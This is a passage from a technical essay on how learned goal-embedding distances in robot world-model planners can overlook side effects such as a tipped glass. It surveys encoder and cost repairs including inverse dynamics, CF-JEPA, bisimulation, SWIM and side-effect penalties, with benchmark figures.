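Researchers built a classifier from a reversible network. It outputs one score per class and many other numbers that play no part in the classification. They took the class scores from one photograph and the other numbers from a second photograph, then ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second photograph but had exactly the 1,000 class scores of the first. The classifier's error on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, was 29.5%, which is within the range of 24.7 to 30.4% for four other networks. The researchers also searched for such pictures for an ordinary network, and found some that looked like one photograph but had nearly the same scores as another.

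Their explanation starts from the information that a picture x holds about its label y. With s for the class scores and n for the other numbers,

I(y; x) = I(y; s) + I(y; n | s)

where I is mutual information. Training raises the first term on the right. Once a few features predict the labels well, it has little reason to move the remaining information from n into s. Time-contrastive training can stop short in much the same way, when the hand alone is enough to tell two moments apart.

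These pictures are artificial, and a list of class scores contains far less information than a typical embedding. The reversible network's full output was different for every picture. The experiment shows that a trained network can ignore obvious content, but not how often a robot would encounter such a case.

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) provides evidence from ordinary photographs. The researchers looked for "CLIP-blind pairs", which are pairs of images with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP's embedding but below 0.6 in DINOv2's. They wrote 300 simple questions about the differences, such as which way a dog is facing, and people answered 95.7% of them correctly. In a second test, with 15 pairs in each of nine categories, the model must match both pictures in a pair to the right captions. Guessing separately for each picture would solve 25% of pairs.

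*Guiding Diffusion-based Reconstruction with Contrastive Signals for Balanced Visual Representation* (2026) compares later encoders and several ways of retraining them. The right-hand column below shows the highest average in that comparison. SigLIP is a newer network of the same kind as CLIP.

| Category | Original CLIP | SigLIP | SigLIP, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| State and condition | 20.0% | 53.3% | 73.3% |
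| Presence of specific features | 13.3% | 20.0% | 26.7% |
| Position and relation | 13.3% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Orientation and direction | 13.3% | 26.7% | 13.3% |
| All nine categories | 19.2% | 37.8% | 43.0% |

A broken glass would probably fall under the state and condition category, where the later encoders improved most. A tipped glass is closer to orientation and a displaced one to position, where these encoders still do badly. However, *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) warns against interpreting single categories, because one pair changes a category's score by 6.67 points. The apparent decline in orientation comes from only two pairs.

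*un²CLIP* (2025) points out that the researchers chose the pairs adversarially against the original CLIP, so that model's low average score is partly a result of that choice. The test also depends on captions, which a goal-embedding distance doesn't use. The search for the original pairs used DINOv2 as its reference, so it could find only pairs that DINOv2 separates. The test therefore provides little evidence about planners that rely on DINOv2, such as DINO-WM.

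### But the photograph shows the glass upright

The best reason to expect a goal-embedding distance to prevent damage is that the goal photograph includes the glass. *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* (2021) describes it as a drawback that cosine distance tries to match the entire goal image, both the robot's position and the objects. For avoiding collateral changes, this is an advantage, because a fallen glass makes the scene less like the photograph and the designer doesn't have to list everything that should stay as it is. If two plans differ only in whether the glass falls, and the encoder registers the fall, the planner will normally choose the plan that leaves the glass standing.

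Usually something else also differs, such as the position of the mug or the hand, and then it matters how much weight the distance gives to the glass. In the example above, the distance reflected the glass's fall, but the planner still chose a plan that included it.

How far the agent is from its goal also matters. In Singh's two-room world, LeWorldModel's learned distance flattens and then falls slightly at long range, from an average of 20.7 when the goal is 100 to 120 units away to 19.9 when it is more than 150 units away. An agent far from its goal could therefore slightly reduce the learned distance by moving away. In 26 of 37 failed attempts at distant goals, the agent finished farther from the goal than it had started. That world has no objects to damage, but the ceiling that Bhosikar and colleagues found on Push-T could similarly keep the learned distance from rising when a glass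 falls.

Matching the whole photograph can reward damage. Suppose somebody puts the glass on the table after the designer takes the photograph. If the arm sweeps the glass off the table and out of view, the scene looks more like the photograph, and the distance falls. It falls further if the encoder gives the glass more weight.

*Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* replaces cosine distance with the number of steps between two images, partly so that the robot's own position counts for less. The arm can return to its place in a few steps, so even a large movement adds little to the distance. But harms that are quick to undo, such as an open gas tap, also add little.

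Probes recover most object positions from these embeddings, but the raw embedding distance made poor use of them in Singh's planning tests. Singh kept the encoder and predictor fixed and changed only the planning cost. Planning with the raw distance reached 26% of goals 100 steps away, while planning with the distance between a linear probe's position estimates reached 88%. On LeWorldModel's released weights, the figures were 14% and 70%. Each figure comes from 50 episodes in one simple world, and each set of weights from a single training run.

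To use a probe this way, the designer also has to know what to measure. A probe for the mug's position does not protect a glass nobody thought about, and a probe for the glass's position may not reveal that the glass has cracked.

High probe accuracy can mislead when harm is rare, because a probe that always answers "safe" will usually be right. In the wax experiment, a probe on the colour embedding was right 87% of the time about whether the wax was too hot. Its balanced accuracy, which gives safe and unsafe cases equal weight, was only 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

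### Adding a penalty for side effects

The designer could penalise the robot for changing the scene. In the simplest version, the planner adds the squared distance from the starting scene, multiplied by a weight λ:

cost = ‖f(o_end) − f(g)‖² + λ‖f(o_end) − f(o_start)‖²

If an upright glass and a tipped one have the same embedding, neither the distance term nor the penalty term changes when the glass falls, whatever the value of λ.

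A larger λ doesn't correct a small weight either. It increases the penalties for a fallen glass and a moved shadow in the same proportion. It also penalizes the robot for moving the mug to the shelf, which is its task. Suppose one number in the embedding gives the mug's position x, from 0 on the table to 1 on the shelf. Its part of the total penalty is (1 − x)² + λx², which is smallest at x = 1 ÷ (1 + λ). With λ at 1, the penalty is lowest when the mug is halfway to the shelf.

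A more targeted penalty compares the scene with a picture of the harm. Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025) built a safety filter that does this in *AnySafe*. The user supplies an image of a failure, and the filter steers the robot away from states whose embeddings are too similar to the image's. In a simulated driving task, a filter that used the world model's raw embeddings distinguished safe states from unsafe ones with a balanced accuracy of 75.5%. Agrawal and colleagues then added a small network, trained on the true distances between positions, to change which states count as similar, and balanced accuracy rose to 94.2%.

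The false positive rate fell from 48.0% with the raw embeddings to 8.2%. Judging from the precision and recall figures, about 78% of states were positive, so "positive" presumably means safe. If so, the raw embeddings misclassified nearly half of the unsafe states as safe, even though the user had supplied a picture of the failure. Raw DINOv2 similarity also worked poorly when a real robot arm swept chocolates across a table. The researchers assume that failure images come from the world model's training data, so the method doesn't yet cover kinds of damage absent from that data.

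A penalty can still help when its encoder misses a great deal. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, penalised an agent for changing what it could achieve later. For an action a in state s, the penalty was

λ · |Q(s, a) − Q(s, ∅)|

where ∅ means doing nothing and Q is the total future reward that the agent could collect under an auxiliary goal. The auxiliary reward was the output of an autoencoder that compressed the agent's whole view to a single number. The researchers tested this in SafeLife, a grid game in which the agent builds or removes patterns of cells and should leave the green ones alone.

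The agent trained with the penalty caused 28%, 39%, 63% and about 75% as many side effects on four tasks as an agent trained without it. The encoder reduced the grid to a single number, so it must have missed nearly all the detail. Turner and colleagues suggest that destroying patterns makes an agent less able to achieve many different goals, so even an arbitrary goal can give some protection.

They also tried a simpler penalty on any change to the grid, measured directly on the cells rather than through an encoder. With this penalty, the agent caused fewer side effects on some tasks but earned less reward. On a task where new cells kept appearing by themselves, it usually earned no reward at all.

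Turner's penalty is less limited by its encoder than a penalty on the embedding's shift, because it can penalise a change that doesn't alter the encoder's current output but affects which outputs the agent can reach later. For example, it might penalise knocking over a glass that then blocks the arm's way. It would not penalise the fall if the glass rolled into a corner and affected nothing else the encoder registers.

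## Can a designer choose what the distance ignores?

A designer can choose which images training treats as positives, or can supply the true state and penalise distances that don't track it, as SCALE does. Either way, someone has to decide in advance which changes count. Most other repairs require less from the designer because they use the robot's recorded actions, how scenes change over time, or the goal image to determine what the distance should register.

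### Keep whatever reveals the action

Inverse dynamics, which preserved the controlled dot in the three-dot test, trains the encoder to keep whatever helps identify the robot's action. A dimming lamp doesn't help identify the action, so training doesn't reward the encoder for keeping it.

Yu, Shevchuk and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Visuomotor Control through Distributional Planning Networks*, built a goal distance on the related idea that any sequence of actions, even a random one, is a perfect plan for reaching wherever it ended. A robot can therefore produce its own training examples by moving at random. For each recorded stretch, a planner adjusts its actions to reduce the distance to the embedding of the last image, and training changes the encoder until the planner recovers the actions the robot took. Several sequences can lead to the same image, so the model learns a probability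 distribution over sequences. The designer supplies only images and actions. With the resulting distance as the reward, robots learned reaching, pushing and rope handling in three simulated and two real settings.

Yu and colleagues wanted an embedding that ignores changes the robot's actions didn't cause. They also warned that ordinary inverse models may leave out things a robot needs to reach its goal.

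Strohm, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves*, tested the ordinary version on their benchmark, SLIM, in which a disc has to push one of several small objects to a coloured zone. LeWorldModel had solved only 3 of 1,200 trials on SLIM, though it solves 98% of episodes on Push-T. A nonlinear probe missed the disc by 163 pixels and the objects by 168, in a frame 512 pixels wide. Always guessing the average position misses by about 165 pixels, so the encoder had discarded the positions of both the disc and the objects.

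The repair adds two terms to LeWorldModel's loss:

‖h(zₜ, zₜ₊₁) − aₜ‖² + ‖h(zₜ, ẑₜ₊₁) − aₜ‖²

Here z is an embedding, ẑ is a predicted embedding, a is the recorded action, and h is the small network that predicts a. The left-hand term trains the encoder, and the right-hand term trains only the predictor. Planning doesn't use h, so it still minimizes the plain distance.

| Version | Success on SLIM |
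|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 0.3% |
| With the predictor term only | 1.0% |
| With the encoder term only | 29.8% |
| With both terms | 34.8% |
| With both terms, but actions shuffled between examples | 0.2% |
| Frozen DINOv2 encoder | 4.8% |
| Frozen DINOv2 encoder with both terms | 16.3% |

The predictor-only and DINOv2 figures come from one training run each, and the others from three. With both terms, the probe's error fell to 8.5 pixels for the disc and 15.1 for the objects. Success was 99% when the disc only had to reach the zone, and 24%, 16% and 0% on three levels of pushing. The 24% is weak evidence of skill, because always moving in one well-chosen direction solves 20% of those scenes. The 16% is stronger evidence, because moving that way solves none of the scenes on that level.

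Strohm and colleagues attribute the original failure to how little of the image changes when the robot acts. Under the same random actions, 0.37% of the frame changes per step on SLIM and 0.64% on Push-T. Doubling the radius of the objects didn't help LeWorldModel, but lighter objects and a larger, faster disc raised its success rate to as much as 53%.

This suggests that the distance may ignore a small glass that the arm seldom touches. It also fits poorly with the slow-feature account. The training scenes have three to six objects and one disc, so most objects stand still at any moment, and their positions differ between recordings. An encoder that favours slow features should have kept those positions. Perhaps the coloured zones and other fixed details filled the embedding first, but the experiments don't test that.

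The repair doesn't always work. When the researchers added walls to the scenes, one training run in five failed. With a larger encoder, the success rate was only 3.3%, and the probe's error in locating the objects rose to 72 pixels.

### When the effect comes later

It is odd that this loss brought the objects back, because the action doesn't determine where they are. Strohm and colleagues present it as an empirical finding. The loss rewards the encoder for keeping the glass only by the amount that the glass adds to what the arm already reveals:

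I(action; glass before and after | arm before and after)

If the arm's two positions fully reveal the action, this is zero, even when the arm knocks the glass over at that moment. The loss neither penalizes nor rewards the encoder for keeping information about the glass.

A delay weakens the link further. Suppose the arm bumps the table at step 10 and the glass topples between steps 14 and 15, while the arm is moving away. The images from steps 14 and 15 show the fall, but the action between them did not cause it. The bump occurs between the images from steps 10 and 11, and the glass is still standing in both, so no pair of consecutive images connects the bump with the fall. The same is true when water spreads slowly from a tipped glass to the mug.

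Comparing images further apart can connect an action to its later effect. A network that has to guess the action at step 10 from the images at steps 10 and 15 could use the fallen glass as a clue. Yu's planner similarly compares the two ends of a longer stretch. But the arm's own positions may still be enough to recover the actions. Strohm and colleagues cite earlier work in which one-step inverse models missed parts of what an agent controls, and they consider their own weak pushing results consistent with it.

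### Setting aside what the robot can't control

Inverse dynamics encourages the encoder to keep information that reveals the action, but the distance still includes everything else in the embedding. *CF-JEPA* (Byrd, Wright and Ha, 2026) therefore divides LeWorldModel's 192 numbers into a controllable part zᶜ of 128 and an uncontrollable part zᵘ of 64. Only the predictor for zᶜ receives the robot's action. One small network learns to predict the action from zᶜ. Another learns to predict it from zᵘ, while training adjusts the encoder to make that prediction fail. The planning cost sums ‖zᶜ − zᶜ_goal‖ over the predicted steps and leaves out zᵘ.

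The test added coloured rectangles that slide along the edges of the picture without covering the task. Every model was trained with the rectangles present. With two rectangles, LeWorldModel solved 1% of episodes on Push-T, 7% on Reacher, 33% on Two-Room and 42% on Cube. The table compares CF-JEPA with a model that applies inverse dynamics to the whole embedding and has no SIGReg.

| Task | Rectangles | Inverse dynamics, whole embedding | CF-JEPA |
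|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 2 | 10% | 48% |
| Push-T | 2 | 86% | 87% |
| Push-T | 16 | 36% | 76% |
| Push-T | 32 | 57% | 68% |
| Push-T | 64 | 27% | 57% |
| Two-Room | 2 | 98% | 95% |
| Two-Room | 16 | 60% | 94% |
| Two-Room | 32 | 46% | 82% |
| Cube | 2 | 84% | 85% |
| Cube | 128 | 73% | 70% |

Some of the rival's training runs collapsed and others didn't, so its results varied widely, and it scored higher on Push-T with 32 rectangles than with 16. Cube is a weak test of perception, because its controller moves the hand directly to a commanded position. Success didn't change even when the camera couldn't see the robot, as long as the goal embedding was usable. In a further test, where the model had to infer the arm's joint angles from the picture, CF-JEPA brought a cube to within 2 cm of its goal in 35% of attempts with 16 rectangles, compared with 22% for the rival.

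CF-JEPA's robustness comes with lower scores on clean pictures. It solved 78% of Push-T episodes and 61% on Reacher, compared with LeWorldModel's published figures of 96% and 86%. Yet its Push-T score rises to 87% when the rectangles are present. Byrd and colleagues suspect that on clean Push-T, information about the block ends up in zᵘ, because SIGReg forces the encoder to put something there and the pictures contain nothing uncontrollable. Probe results support this explanation. In the model trained with rectangles, the share of variation that a probe could read from zᶜ was 0.10 higher for the block's position and 0.07 higher for its angle.

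Information about a glass could also end up in zᵘ. If tipping the glass shifts zᵘ by 3 and leaves zᶜ unchanged, the squared distance over the whole embedding would rise from 0 to 9 in a scene that otherwise matches the goal, while the distance CF-JEPA's planner uses would stay at 0. This could happen because training removes from zᵘ only information that reveals the action, and a glass that hardly ever falls reveals almost nothing about the action. The method also assumes that the uncontrollable part of the scene never affects the controllable part. Byrd and colleagues say that a person working next to the robot would break this assumption.

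### Scenes that behave alike

Bisimulation takes a different view of when two scenes are the same. It compares what they lead to. For scenes s and s′, the distance is

d(s, s′) = |r(s) − r(s′)| + γW(s, s′)

where r is the expected reward, γ is a discount below 1, and W is the average distance between the scenes that follow, matched up as favourably as possible. A table under a bright lamp and the same table under a dim one earn the same reward and develop in the same way, so their distance is zero however different they look.

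By the same reasoning, the distance between a scene with an upright glass and the same scene with a tipped one can be zero. Suppose the reward depends only on the mug, and the glass never affects how the arm or the mug moves. Let D be the largest distance between any two scenes that differ only in the glass. The reward term is zero for every such pair, and the scenes that follow also differ at most in the glass, so D ≤ γD. Since γ is below 1, D must be zero.

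Now suppose the reward drops by 1 at every step while the glass is down. If the glass stays down in one case and up in the other, the distance between the two becomes 1 + γ + γ² + …, which is 10 for a γ of 0.9. So the reward term can stop the distance from ignoring the glass, but only if someone has included the glass in the reward.

Toso and colleagues left the reward term out of JEPA-Bisim. They acknowledge that it keeps apart scenes that develop alike but earn different rewards. They argue that a general world model doesn't need it, because such models learn from recordings without rewards. Their loss for two recorded scenes with embeddings w and w′ is

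(‖w − w′‖ − γ‖T(w, a) − T(w′, a′)‖)²

where T predicts the next embedding. Without rewards, the argument about D applies to every pair of scenes, so a constant embedding brings this loss to zero. Toso and colleagues prevent that with a term that keeps the embeddings spread out. It spares the direction in which the pretrained features vary most, which in their pictures mainly reflects the background. The spread term, then, does much of the work of keeping different mug positions apart.

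The tests used four altered backgrounds and a set of moving dots, none of which appeared in JEPA-Bisim's training. On PointMaze, DINO-WM lost an average of 21.5% of its original 80% success rate. A version also trained on randomly recoloured backgrounds lost 7.8% of its original 82%. JEPA-Bisim started at 78% and lost nothing on average. On Push-T, with only 1,000 training samples, DINO-WM fell from 48% to an average of about 25%, and JEPA-Bisim fell from 36% to about 33%. Each condition had 50 episodes. With an encoder trained from scratch instead of DINOv2, JEPA-Bisim lost 29.4% on PointMaze, so much of its robustness comes from the pretrained features.

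The dots pass over the maze without touching the agent, and the backgrounds don't affect it either, so we should expect bisimulation to ignore both. We should expect it to ignore a fallen glass in a corner too, because the glass also doesn't affect the agent.

### Weights on a list of quantities

SCALE gives every listed quantity equal weight, and Hu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *SWIM*, learn the weights from recorded actions. The designer supplies all the state variables the simulator offers. A network then has to guess the action from the current state q and the change in state over the next one to eight planning steps. It sees the change in variable k only after multiplication by a weight gₖ between 0 and 1. A penalty pulls all the weights down, so a variable keeps a high weight only if its changes help to explain the action. The target for the embedding distance becomes

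D²(q, q′) = Σₖ gₖ(qₖ − qₖ′)²

As with SCALE, planning needs only images.

With the best penalty for each task, success on five simulated manipulation tasks was 1.0 to 6.0 percentage points higher than with equal weights. The largest gain, from 33.4% to 39.4%, was on a scene with a drawer, a window and buttons. With one fixed penalty for all tasks, the average gain was about 1 point and appeared in all five training runs. The researchers also added 26 irrelevant variables to the 22 that describe the Cube task. None of the added variables received a weight above 0.31. In a single training run, success fell from 75.5% to 74.2% with equal weights on all 48 variables, and learned weights brought it back to 75.2%.

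The weights measure how much a variable reveals about the action, not how much it matters to the designer. On Cube, with a fairly strong penalty, only five variables kept a weight of at least 0.5: the hand's height, the block's height and three that describe the arm's joints. The block's horizontal position had a weight below 0.5, even though the task is to move the block.

Learned weights could remove protection that equal weights provide. Suppose a variable records the glass as 1 when tipped and 0 when upright, and the glass is tipped in 1% of frames. The standard deviation is about 0.1, so after standardisation a tipped glass is ten units from an upright one and adds about 100 to the squared target distance. A mug two standard deviations out of place adds 4. If the glass had a learned weight of 0.05, because its state is only weakly related to the action, it would add about 5. Hu, Bo and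 colleagues include the general risk in their bound on planning error, as a term for the gap between the learned weights and those the task calls for. They also note that SWIM depends on the variables supplied and on the behaviour in the recordings.

### Leaving directions out of the cost

Jang and Ryoo (2026), in *Latent Projection for Latent Planning*, leave the encoder and predictor untouched and change only the cost. They fit a matrix A to recorded embeddings so that the next embedding is roughly Az plus noise. SIGReg pushes the covariance of the embeddings towards the identity matrix I at every step. If it succeeds, the part carried over and the noise have to add up to I:

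AAᵀ + noise covariance = I

The noise covariance is therefore I − AAᵀ. A direction that A multiplies by λ at each step has an uncertainty of 1 − λ², which is 0.02 for a λ of 0.99 and 0.91 for a λ of 0.3. The new cost measures distance only along the k most predictable directions. Jang and Ryoo restrict A to a class of matrices for which those directions are the same at every planning horizon. They choose k for each task by measuring planning success on separate episodes.

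Dropping selected directions from the distance helped a lot on Two-Room and two PointMaze mazes, by up to 54.7 percentage points when the planner looked ten steps ahead. Push-T needed all the directions. On Reacher and Cube, dropping directions at random worked about as well as selecting which ones to drop.

The fit uses no actions, so it reflects whatever the robot did in the recordings. A lamp that never changes within a recording has a λ of 1 and no uncertainty, so it is among the first things the cost keeps. The cost also keeps a glass that nobody touches, but may drop one that people keep moving. Choosing k by task success wouldn't reveal this omission, since success doesn't depend on the glass.

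### Modelling only the difference from the goal

A designer can also use the goal image to guide what the model learns. *Goal-Aware Prediction* (Nair, Savarese and Finn, 2020) encodes the current and goal images together and trains the model to reconstruct only the difference between them. Later frames from the robot's own recordings serve as goals, so nobody has to label the data.

Nair, Savarese and Finn narrow the model because of a theorem about which errors matter. Let c₁ be the true final cost of the best plan and cᵢ the true final cost of another plan. The planner's choice stays within ε of the best if the error in the predicted cost is below ε for the best plan and below (cᵢ − c₁) − ε for every plan that is more than ε worse. If the best cost is 1 and ε is 0.5, the error must be below 0.5 for the best plan but only below 8.5 for a plan of cost 10. In a simple navigation test, adding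 noise to the predictions for the best tenth of plans badly reduced success, while the same noise in the worst tenth had almost no effect. They report that their model was more accurate on the states that matter for the task and outperformed ordinary latent models on a range of visual tasks.

The upright glass shows a weakness of this approach. The glass looks the same in the current picture and the goal photograph, so the difference between them is blank there, and the model can leave the glass out. But a model that leaves out the glass can't predict that the arm will hit it. The glass appears in the difference only after the arm has knocked it over.

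The training goals make this worse. If the goal always comes from later in the same recording, and fallen glasses stay down, every recorded fall makes the scene more like its goal. In training, a fall never counts as a move away from what somebody wanted. This follows from the training scheme, but the researchers did not test it.

### Where the choice ends up

| Repair | What the designer supplies | What changes | Result | Harm it could miss |
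|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributional Planning Networks | images and actions from random movement | encoder, so that planning recovers the actions | reaching, pushing and rope handling without a hand-written reward | one that the arm's positions make redundant |
| Inverse dynamics | recorded actions | encoder and predictor losses | 0.3% to 34.8% on SLIM | one that follows its cause after a delay |
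| CF-JEPA | recorded actions and the size of each part | losses, and a cost on one part only | 57% against 27% on Push-T with 64 rectangles | one encoded in the part that the cost leaves out |
| JEPA-Bisim | recordings and a pretrained encoder | an added encoder | about 33% against 25% on altered Push-T | one that doesn't affect how the rest of the scene develops |
| SWIM | a list of state variables and recorded actions | target for the distance | 1.0 to 6.0 points above equal weights | one not on the list, or with a low weight |
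| Latent Projection | recordings and a test of success | cost only | up to 54.7 points in navigation, little elsewhere | one in an unpredictable direction |
| Goal-Aware Prediction | recordings, with later frames as goals | what the model reconstructs | lower error on states that matter for the task | a collision with something that already matches the goal |

Each repair seems to make what matters depend on a label, a reward, a dataset or an action signal rather than on the encoder. The best evidence is the test with shuffled actions on SLIM, where the network, the loss and the amount of computation stayed the same but success disappeared once the actions no longer matched the images. SWIM's weights also come from the recorded actions, and they are applied to a list that somebody supplied.

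But the encoder and its anti-collapse term also affect what the distance ignores. On SLIM, the objects reappeared in the embedding even though the actions don't determine them. On clean Push-T, CF-JEPA's action signal apparently didn't prevent the block from being encoded in the part of the embedding that the cost ignores. JEPA-Bisim needed a pretrained encoder to be robust. Latent Projection can select only among directions that a frozen encoder already provides, and on several tasks the selection made little difference. Goal-Aware Prediction uses the goal image as its signal, so it doesn't quite fit the list either, unless an image counts as a label.

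The signals also differ in whether a designer can use them to specify which changes are harmful. A designer can't use recorded actions or predictability to specify that a fallen glass is worse than a moved shadow, but can use a reward. A list of state variables also works if the designer sets the glass's weighting by hand instead of learning it, though the encoder would still need recordings in which glasses fall.
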